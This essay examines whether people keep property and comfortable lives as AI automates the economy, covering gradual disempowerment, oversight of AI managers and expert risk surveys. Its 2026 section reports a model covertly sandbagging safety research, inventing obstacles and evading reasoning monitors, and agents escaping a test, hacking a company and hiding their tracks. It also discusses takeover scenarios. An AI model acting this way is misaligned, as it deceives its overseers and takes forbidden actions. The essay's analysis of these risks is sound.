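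An AI with abundant resources would not necessarily leave people any. The Earth catches slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that used the rest could easily spare Earth's share. Yudkowsky compares asking for that light to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he would never miss but might still refuse to give. Rich people do give away far more than this, but to people and causes they care about. An AI might leave people their sunlight if it gave human interests even a billionth of the weight of its other goals, but it would have no such reason to do so if it gave them no weight.

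Scott Alexander thinks property could survive if companies succeed at the kind of alignment they attempt now, though he accepts that nobody would keep anything if AI were misaligned. Each company writes a specification of how its AI should behave and trains the AI to follow it. A future specification might tell the AI to serve its users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board. Alexander doubts that anyone would have much time to change this approach between the first AI that works like a good remote employee and the first superintelligence. The superintelligence would then obey the law too, and money and shares would keep their value.

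Critics reply that training an AI on a rule may not give it the goal of following that rule. Companies reward their models for behaving as the specification describes, mostly on ordinary requests. A model might behave differently in a situation unlike any in its training, such as a real chance to take over. The wording of the rules also matters. OpenAI's specification tells its models not to act as enforcers of the law. An AI that followed this rule wouldn't steal a pensioner's shares, but it might not stop another AI from stealing them.

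Alexander concedes that no current method of alignment carries over fully to new situations. He argues that in any future where people survive, someone will have found a method that does, and that it could well work by making AI systems follow a specification. This is a reasonable argument about what happens to property if alignment succeeds, but not a reason to expect that it will.

Owners could also lose their property to an AI that cared about everyone, since it might see no point in preserving whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took charge. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that AI might change the world so thoroughly that property relations lose all meaning. Someone with $1,700 could gain from this, though a billionaire might regret it. People without starting capital would need an AI that was generous as well as law-abiding.

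### How a lawful economy could outgrow people

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) expects people's share of the world's wealth to shrink rapidly even if AIs respect property, the transition is slow and peaceful, and people own all the wealth at the start.

The speed depends on how much faster AI-held wealth grows than human wealth. If people begin with 99 percent of all wealth and AIs with 1 percent, then after t years

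human share = 99 / (99 + e^(g × t))

Here e is about 2.718, g is the gap between the two growth rates, and growth compounds continuously. For a gap of 10 percentage points a year, g is 0.1. People's share reaches half when e^(g × t) equals 99, which takes about 4.6 / g years.

| AI wealth grows faster by | People own half after | People own 1 percent after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 230 years | 460 years |
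| 10 points a year | 46 years | 92 years |
| 30 points a year | 15 years | 31 years |

People could become much richer even as their share of all wealth shrank. If human wealth grew by 20 percent a year and AI wealth by 30 percent, people would be almost 10,000 times richer by the time they owned only half of everything. Millidge expects living standards to rise during such a transition, possibly to a level that today's billionaires can't buy.

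Land would still be a problem for tenants, whose savings could not keep up if rents grew as fast as AI wealth.

### What sets the gap

The gap depends partly on how much people spend. Suppose people and AIs both earn 30 percent a year after costs, the AIs reinvest everything, and people spend a tenth of their wealth each year. AI wealth then grows 10 percentage points faster, but this gap lasts only if people keep spending a tenth of their wealth even after becoming thousands of times richer. If they spent the same number of dollars every year instead, their share of total wealth would fall only from 99 percent to about 98.5 percent. So their share would shrink much only if their spending rose with their wealth or they earned lower returns than the AIs.

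Millidge thinks people would earn lower returns, and compares them to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but most of the growth came from factories, railways and other new kinds of capital. Many industrialists began with a small loan, bought one factory or mine, and expanded by reinvesting the profits, so landowners had little chance to buy in.

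An index fund would not fully solve this problem, because it holds established companies and much of the growth might happen in new ones. Philip Trammell, by contrast, thinks buying a share of the whole economy is already fairly easy. The disagreement is partly about whether AI-run companies would need outside investors. A company building a data centre for billions of dollars has to raise money from someone, whereas a software business might pay for its own growth.

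AIs could also gain wealth by working with capital that people own. Suppose an AI can earn $1 million a year from a machine, but the human owner can't tell and charges only $900,000 in rent. The AI keeps $100,000 and can invest it. To prevent this, owners would have to know what every machine was worth to every AI, which is especially hard when the economy is changing quickly. Millidge points out that even if newcomers capture only 1 percent of value in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically, falling to half after 69 rounds.

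A leak of 1 percent may be less serious than it sounds. If only newly created wealth leaks, people would still own half of all wealth after it had doubled about 138 times. Energy use would have to double about 113 times to go from humanity's present level to the output of every star in 4 billion galaxies. If wealth grew no faster than energy use, people would still own more than half of it when there was nothing left to expand into. But Millidge thinks existing owners have probably captured less than half of the value in past transitions. With a 50 percent leak, people would own about 42 percent of all wealth after three doublings.

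In the simplest model of capital, whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce, so they don't lose their share to others. Paul Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* describes this model and calls it naive and empirically untenable. The model would be closer to the truth if people solved alignment. In the LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one commenter imagines an industrial revolution in which aristocrats own some percentage of the capital, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers are fully devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would have kept their share. People would also keep their share, apart from what they spent, if their AIs handed over every dollar the AIs earned.

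For now, the law also keeps wealth from passing to AIs, because an AI can't own anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new type of corporation that AIs would run and people would own. The paper responds to the worry about disempowerment partly by pointing out that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is a fair answer today, but it doesn't apply to people who have already lost those powers.

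### What happened to the aristocrats

One commenter on LessWrong objected to Millidge's example because the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that kept their wealth. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, and only a small fraction of their descendants could live on rent from land today. Revolutions and land reforms also took many estates by force, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from peaceful dilution.

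Millidge thinks that many descendants of aristocrats live at least as well as they would have without the Industrial Revolution, since modern medicine and travel are worth more to them than a lord's power over tenants. This is an encouraging precedent for living comfortably with little influence. But an aristocrat's great-grandchild could become a lawyer or an engineer after the estate was gone, while a family that lost its capital after full automation could not earn a living through work.

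Another commenter argued that peaceful disempowerment might not be bad, because sophisticated AIs could deserve to control the future just as human children do. Someone replied by asking for all of the commenter's possessions. They were debating whether people should mind losing their share, which doesn't affect whether people could still pay for food and housing.

### Owning machines that nobody can check

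People who keep a large share of the wealth may not control it. Millidge notes that shareholders already have little power over managers, who know far more about the business and care more about each decision. An investor with shares in thousands of companies can hardly supervise any of them. AI managers would also work faster than their owners and might understand the business much better.

Checking a sample of an AI's decisions would catch only some kinds of failure. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day for a family's investment fund, and the family pays someone to check 20 of them at random. If one decision in 1,000 is bad, the checker will look at about seven bad ones a year. If only one in 10 million is bad, but it gives away the entire fund, the checker will almost certainly miss it. The checker also has to recognize a bad decision, which may be impossible if the AI's strategy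 is too complicated for a person to follow.

Owners would have good reasons to check their AI systems' work less and less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that companies will find it profitable to let AI act without verification, while a shrinking group of people takes responsibility for the results. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One insists on human review and grows by 27 percent a year, while the other lets AI decide everything and grows by 30 percent. After about 30 years, the first company will be half the size of the second. Its owners would have kept control of their capital by accepting the dilution that Millidge describes.

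*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. Its argument resembles Drago and Laine's, but it covers not only companies and governments but also culture, which has always needed human audiences. If machines replaced human participation, each AI might do exactly what someone had asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people wanted.

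Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep their wealth and may live very well on dividends or public payments, but almost all economic activity serves purposes they didn't choose. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AIs might outbid them for land and energy, or human customers might become such a small part of the market that companies stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on. Entertainment could remain cheap and plentiful even as food became expensive.

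People could still live comfortably if the relative case held. The step from there to the absolute case is the weaker part of the argument, because people who were still rich in absolute terms would still attract sellers. A bakery can make a profit in a city full of data centres as long as its customers pay enough to cover its rent and electricity. So the argument depends on land and energy becoming too expensive, or on people losing the money they live on.

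### Removing slow people from government

Governments would face similar pressure to stop relying on human judgement. Suppose one country lets an AI block cyberattacks on its power grid within a second, while another requires an official to approve each response, which takes ten minutes. After a few blackouts, the second country's government will probably let the AI act first and inform the official afterwards.

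Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to cause many such changes in defence and economic planning. A country that kept people in charge for the sake of its citizens could fall behind countries that did not. AI systems would also cost less than officials and could work continuously. Rulers might also prefer them because officials sometimes take bribes, build up power of their own or refuse orders.

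Elections could continue through this. Ministers might ask an AI which law to pass, how to word it and what the existing law meant, and then sign the result. Judges might find the new laws too complicated to interpret without the same AI. Voters could replace the ministers, but their successors would have to rely on the same advice.

Paying everyone a stipend from taxes on AI companies might even speed up the loss of control, because it would create the kind of government Drago and Laine warn about, one that doesn't need its citizens financially. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as moving the burden from the economy to the state, which would have to remain trustworthy under more pressure.

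Governments have resisted the pressure in at least one important area. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gains much from a faster decision to start a nuclear war, so this was probably an easy case. The agreement also covers only the final decision, and a president with five minutes to respond might have to trust an AI's judgement that missiles were on their way.

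Delegating a decision doesn't have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that definition, a parliament that let AI run the tax office would still be in control if it could take the job back, though this might be very difficult after thirty years without human tax officials.

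### Whether people would push back

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out most of politics. In that paper, one loss of influence leads to another and almost nothing slows the process. Jedlička objects that people interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. Fear of advanced AI might cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Countries might also adopt AI at different speeds, or reverse course after a disaster.

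Other critics argue that people who owned truthful, obedient AIs could ask them whether something was going wrong, and could change the system if the answer was yes or if living conditions became obviously terrible. This would be a strong defence as long as the AIs stayed truthful and their owners stayed in charge. But competition might tempt companies to give up some truthfulness for better performance, and an AI with no legal rights could still gain influence by managing property for owners who had stopped paying attention.

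*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post on the GreaterWrong forum site, argues that giving everyone a loyal personal AI would help but would not be enough, because corporations and states also have power and would have AIs too. In its illustration, individuals have 60 percent of the agency, while corporations and states have 20 percent each. A citizen's AI would not automatically win an argument with a government's AI.

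Jedlička is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, and AI companies already face plenty of political opposition in 2026. But people tend to protest when their lives get worse. If crime fell, dividends rose and public services improved while people lost control, many might see nothing to fight. By the time their living standards fell, they might no longer have an effective way to resist. A loss of control is therefore more plausible if people live comfortably, at least at first, and it would also be harder to reverse.

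### What the AI systems of 2026 show

Some evidence about how well current AI systems follow instructions comes from a report on catastrophic risks that Anthropic published in August 2026. One of its three subjects was misalignment in high-stakes settings, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The evaluation group METR reviewed that part in October. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. It agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is reassuring about 2026, but full automation would remove those limits.

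In November, OpenAI said its model GPT-6 Astra had been abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist when it worked on some safety research. To test this, researchers gave it pairs of coding tasks, one resembling safety research and the other resembling work on making AI more capable. As Zvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden checklist for the safety tasks and 16 percent for the others. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

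*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that the paired tasks had the same technical content and differed only in things like variable names, comments and documentation. The gap was still 5 points when OpenAI left out the tasks that Astra openly refused. It shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI also left out every case where Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives that the model had not written down.

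These tests are a small example of an owner not getting what an AI appears to deliver, although nobody lost any property. OpenAI's monitoring system mostly missed the behaviour. One researcher made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to a different model. Owners with several independent AI systems could compare them in the same way, but this would not reveal a fault that all the systems shared.

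In July, OpenAI's agents disregarded other people's property more directly when they escaped from a secure test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor its models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". The pause is a modest example of the resistance Jedlička expects, since people noticed a problem and slowed down.

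The trend is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says GPT-6 Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, but could evade monitoring of its written reasoning when testers told it to. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, did about as well on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which weakens good results as evidence. The newsletter Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model's awareness of testing made Apollo's tests much less informative.

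These findings show that current models sometimes break rules or quietly do less than they should, and that people can still catch at least some of this. They don't show whether a much more capable AI would respect property. No current model could take over a country's banks and police, so nobody has seen what a model would do if it could.

### How people could find out

Better evidence on misalignment would have to come from methods other than watching models behave well. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal, then ask investigators who don't know the goal to find it. In an exercise that Anthropic described in 2025, three of four teams succeeded. If investigators could reliably do this with models much more capable than themselves, including models trying to conceal their goals, people would have good reason to trust a finding that a model had no hidden goal. Even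 so, no test would have fully reproduced the opportunity open to the first AI able to seize everything.

Dilution should be easier to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's. A government could also publish how much wealth AI systems control, whether or not they legally own it, and how fast it grows. If human wealth kept pace with the economy through several doublings, Millidge's forecast would look wrong. If AI-controlled wealth grew 10 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, people would have a few decades to respond.

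Kulveit and colleagues propose recording how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. These records would help show whether people still steered events, but not whether people could reclaim the decisions they had handed over. A legislature could test this by ordering an AI-run agency to make a policy change that its AI opposed, or by returning the agency to human officials for a month. If the agency obeyed and kept working, people would still have control that they were choosing not to use. If food deliveries or pension payments stopped, the legislature would have learned that it could no longer give such an order without unacceptable harm.

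## Whether the reasons against a comfortable outcome are independent

Even if AI systems obeyed every order, a stipend could still fall behind rents, or a new ruler could cancel it. Some critics think the comfortable outcome would fail for several such reasons at once, so removing one would not save it. Such a failure is overdetermined, which means it has two or more causes, each enough by itself. For example, if a railway bridge has collapsed and the drivers are on strike, repairing the bridge won't make the trains run.

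Zvi comes close to saying this about the future that Trammell and Patel describe, in which a few families own galaxies. He sees no path to that future, even if researchers solved every technical problem, including alignment.

### What the scenario assumes and what comfort requires

Zvi objects largely that Trammell and Patel leave important assumptions unstated. Their scenario requires people to survive, hold most of the capital, invest sensibly even though machines are smarter than they are, and have their property respected forever, however much they own. Proposals to tax the owners also assume a government that can collect the tax, and perhaps a democratic one. Zvi agrees that inequality would grow without limit if all of this held, along with the assumptions they do state.

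A comfortable outcome requires less. The table replaces Zvi's unstated assumptions with weaker conditions and adds one about prices.

| Assumption on Zvi's list | What comfort requires |
|---|---|
| The world continues to support people | People survive |
| People hold most of the capital | Everyone has a claim to some income, from property, public payments or gifts |
| Others respect property forever and at any scale | Whoever has power honours modest claims |
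| People make sound investment decisions | People don't lose their claims through trickery or bad decisions |
| Not on the list | The income keeps up with the price of land and energy |

An objection can defeat Trammell and Patel's scenario without ruling out a comfortable outcome, because people could live comfortably on a flat and a stipend even if nobody recognized their ownership of galaxies. For example, Zvi expects that AIs with property rights would end up with all the capital, but those AIs might still pay people a pension.

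### How the odds combine

Suppose each of the five conditions for a comfortable outcome has an 80 percent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If a single cause decides all of them, they either all hold or all fail, and the chance is 80 percent. The chance is lowest, at zero, if no two conditions can fail at once, because the five 20 percent chances of failure then add up to 100 percent.

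| Chance of each condition | All five hold if independent | All five hold if they stand or fall together | All five hold if no two can fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 95% | 75% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% | 0% |
| 60% | 8% | 60% | Impossible, since the failures would add up to 200% |

Failure can be likely without being overdetermined, meaning that two or more conditions fail at once. If comfort requires five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance of holding, it fails 67 percent of the time. Exactly one condition fails 41 percent of the time, and fixing that condition would have been enough. Failure is overdetermined only the other 26 percent of the time. If each condition has a 60 percent chance of holding, comfort fails 92 percent of the time, and failure is overdetermined 66 percent of the time.

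So besides listing many things that might go wrong, the critics have to show that each is fairly likely, or that several tend to go wrong together.

### Causes that several conditions share

Successful alignment would make most of the conditions on the list more likely to hold. AI systems that did what people intended would be unlikely to kill them, could guard their property and could warn them about a bad contract. Suppose alignment has an 80 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding, and if it fails, each has a 20 percent chance. Each condition still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 62 percent, compared with 33 percent if they were independent.

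This also changes how much fixing one condition would help. Guaranteeing one of five independent conditions would raise the chance of comfort only from 33 to 41 percent, while guaranteeing alignment in the alignment example would raise it from 62 to 77 percent. Several conditions may fail together in a bad future, but one remedy could have prevented most of those failures.

A working democracy could also support several conditions, since the same parliament can fund a stipend, keep the courts running and reserve land for housing. But if people have lost their influence, it can help only through the laws and instructions it left behind.

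Having several competing powers is a less dependable protection. Rivals can stop one another from seizing everything, but competition also pushes each of them to hand decisions to faster machines. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that AIs in an industrial race might be willing to keep people alive, but if they could not coordinate, each might find that doing so set it back too far.

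The speed of AI progress affects several conditions too. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts between 19 May and 10 June. The median expert put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert also saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the experts expected little change in the number of authoritarian states. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises the risk of catastrophe by leaving less time to adapt.

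Rapid AI progress would also make a comfortable life cheaper to provide. In the next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050 if progress was rapid, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. With rapid progress, a government could therefore afford a stipend more easily, but it would be less likely to answer to the people who needed the money.

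### Failures that exclude each other

Owners of capital could prosper while everyone else is stuck, or they could be dispossessed. Both can't be true at the same time, so they can't overdetermine an outcome, although owners could prosper for a century and then lose everything. A critic who gives each forecast a 70 percent chance at any one date has made a mistake, because the probabilities add up to 140 percent.

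Two failures that cannot both happen are more likely to prevent a comfortable outcome than two independent failures with the same odds. If each of these two has a 30 percent chance, one or the other happens 60 percent of the time. If they were independent, at least one would happen only 51 percent of the time, because they would sometimes happen together. Someone with no savings gains nothing if billionaires lose their shares, unless part of the money goes to the public.

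Zvi describes another pair of problems, only one of which can apply. If AIs are allowed to own property, they end up with all the capital. If they aren't, they will find it hard to buy, sell and make contracts, and the property system may stop working. The law has to choose, so avoiding one problem means facing the other. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects people to keep most of the world's wealth, but less so for someone who needs only a small, secure part of it.

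### Several routes to an income

People can get an income from property, public transfers, private charity or an AI that wants them to do well. One is enough, so having several possible routes supports the optimists' case. If each route has a 30 percent chance of being open and the four are independent, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one is open. People who start without capital cannot get income from property, which lowers their chance to 66 percent. If all the routes open or close together, the chance is 30 percent for everyone.

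The reasons are probably partly independent. A hostile AI that had taken control could close all four routes, but a dictator might stop public payments and still let rich people give to charity. Expropriation could close one route and open another if the government used the seized shares to pay everybody.

The loss of wages could also make public transfers more likely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report that economists gave a universal basic income less than a 1 percent chance of becoming American policy by the end of 2026, though some respondents thought rapid AI progress would eventually make one inevitable. The low figure for 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do after wages collapsed. But these respondents were thinking about a country whose voters still had power.

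These routes each help with only part of the problem. A person with a generous income still has to survive and be able to afford land and energy.

### Whether long chains of assumptions weaken both sides

Séb Krier warns against forecasts that combine many assumptions. He compares the problem to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts. A story in which generals seize an AI company during a war can't be more probable than the bare statement that its owners will lose their shares, though it may sound more convincing, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen. Krier finds long-range predictions interesting, but rarely informative enough to act on now.

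The warning weakens detailed stories on both sides. Plan A needs a treaty, inspections, permits and a dividend, while the pessimistic story needs lost wages to lead to lost votes, and lost votes to lead to lost income. But neither side has to rely on a single story. A comfortable outcome can fail to happen for many unrelated reasons, and any of several sources of income can bring it about. Refuting the most detailed version of either forecast therefore does little to weaken the other versions.

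Anyone can also make a forecast look hopeless by dividing it into more steps. If a critic split the five conditions into ten and gave each an 80 percent chance, the product would fall from 33 to 11 percent, although nothing in the world had changed. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating how likely each condition is once the earlier ones have held, instead of using 80 percent every time. In the alignment example, learning that people had survived would raise the chance that alignment had succeeded from 80 to 95 percent, which would in turn raise the chance of each remaining condition from 80 to about 91 percent.

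Brian Albrecht says he has no good intuition about life across galaxies in a thousand years, and thinks it reasonable to start from basic economics. Zvi replies that the basics may not hold, and that even "wealth" and "consumption" may lose their present meaning. That is a fair objection to economists' models of the far future, but it should also make Zvi less confident in his own expectation that AIs would take control.

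### Published estimates

Several of the surveys described here cover one part of the question, but none asked how people would live with neither wages nor power. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that bears on whether people will stop earning at all. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this by 2050 if it happened. AGI as the survey defines it falls short of full automation, because the definition covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person.

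Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2116. The two events are nearly identical, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

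The same researchers also estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Subtracting either figure from 100 percent would not give the chance of a comfortable outcome, because disempowered people might still live comfortably.

Kauk put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026 (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their typical answer matched the higher of the human medians. This adds less evidence than the number of models suggests, because their answers are far from independent. The models learned from much of the same text, which may well have included the earlier surveys.

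Redwood Research's post estimates that if misaligned AIs took power, the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent and about half of all people would be expected to die. The extinction risk consists of 15 percent from industrial expansion, 4 percent from AIs that want people dead and about 5 percent from the takeover itself. The total is 24 percent if these risks never overlap and about 22 percent if they are independent, a small difference because each risk is small. The post is labeled as low-effort notes, and one reader gave at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that such AIs would care about people even slightly. Survivors might not be comfortable either, since an AI that cared only a little could keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere.

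Overlap matters much more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. But the categories overlap, so an AI that helped design a biological weapon could count under two of them. If the other catastrophes happened only alongside one caused by dangerous AI capabilities, the chance of at least one would be about 22 percent. The threshold for a catastrophe was also low for this purpose, since $100 billion in losses counted but would not end comfort for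 most people.

Even with practical safeguards, the risk of power centralization stayed above 10 percent, as did the risk of inequality and unemployment. A government captured by a few people could cause both, so the two risks are probably not independent.

Economists are more optimistic about living standards. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey by Karger and colleagues, reports that 69 economists took part between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave very rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance. If it happened, they expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. Karger and colleagues also found that the economists expected the median household's income to rise from about $80,600 to $100,000 after inflation. Inequality and ordinary living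 standards both rise in this forecast, but 55 percent of adults are still in the labour force.
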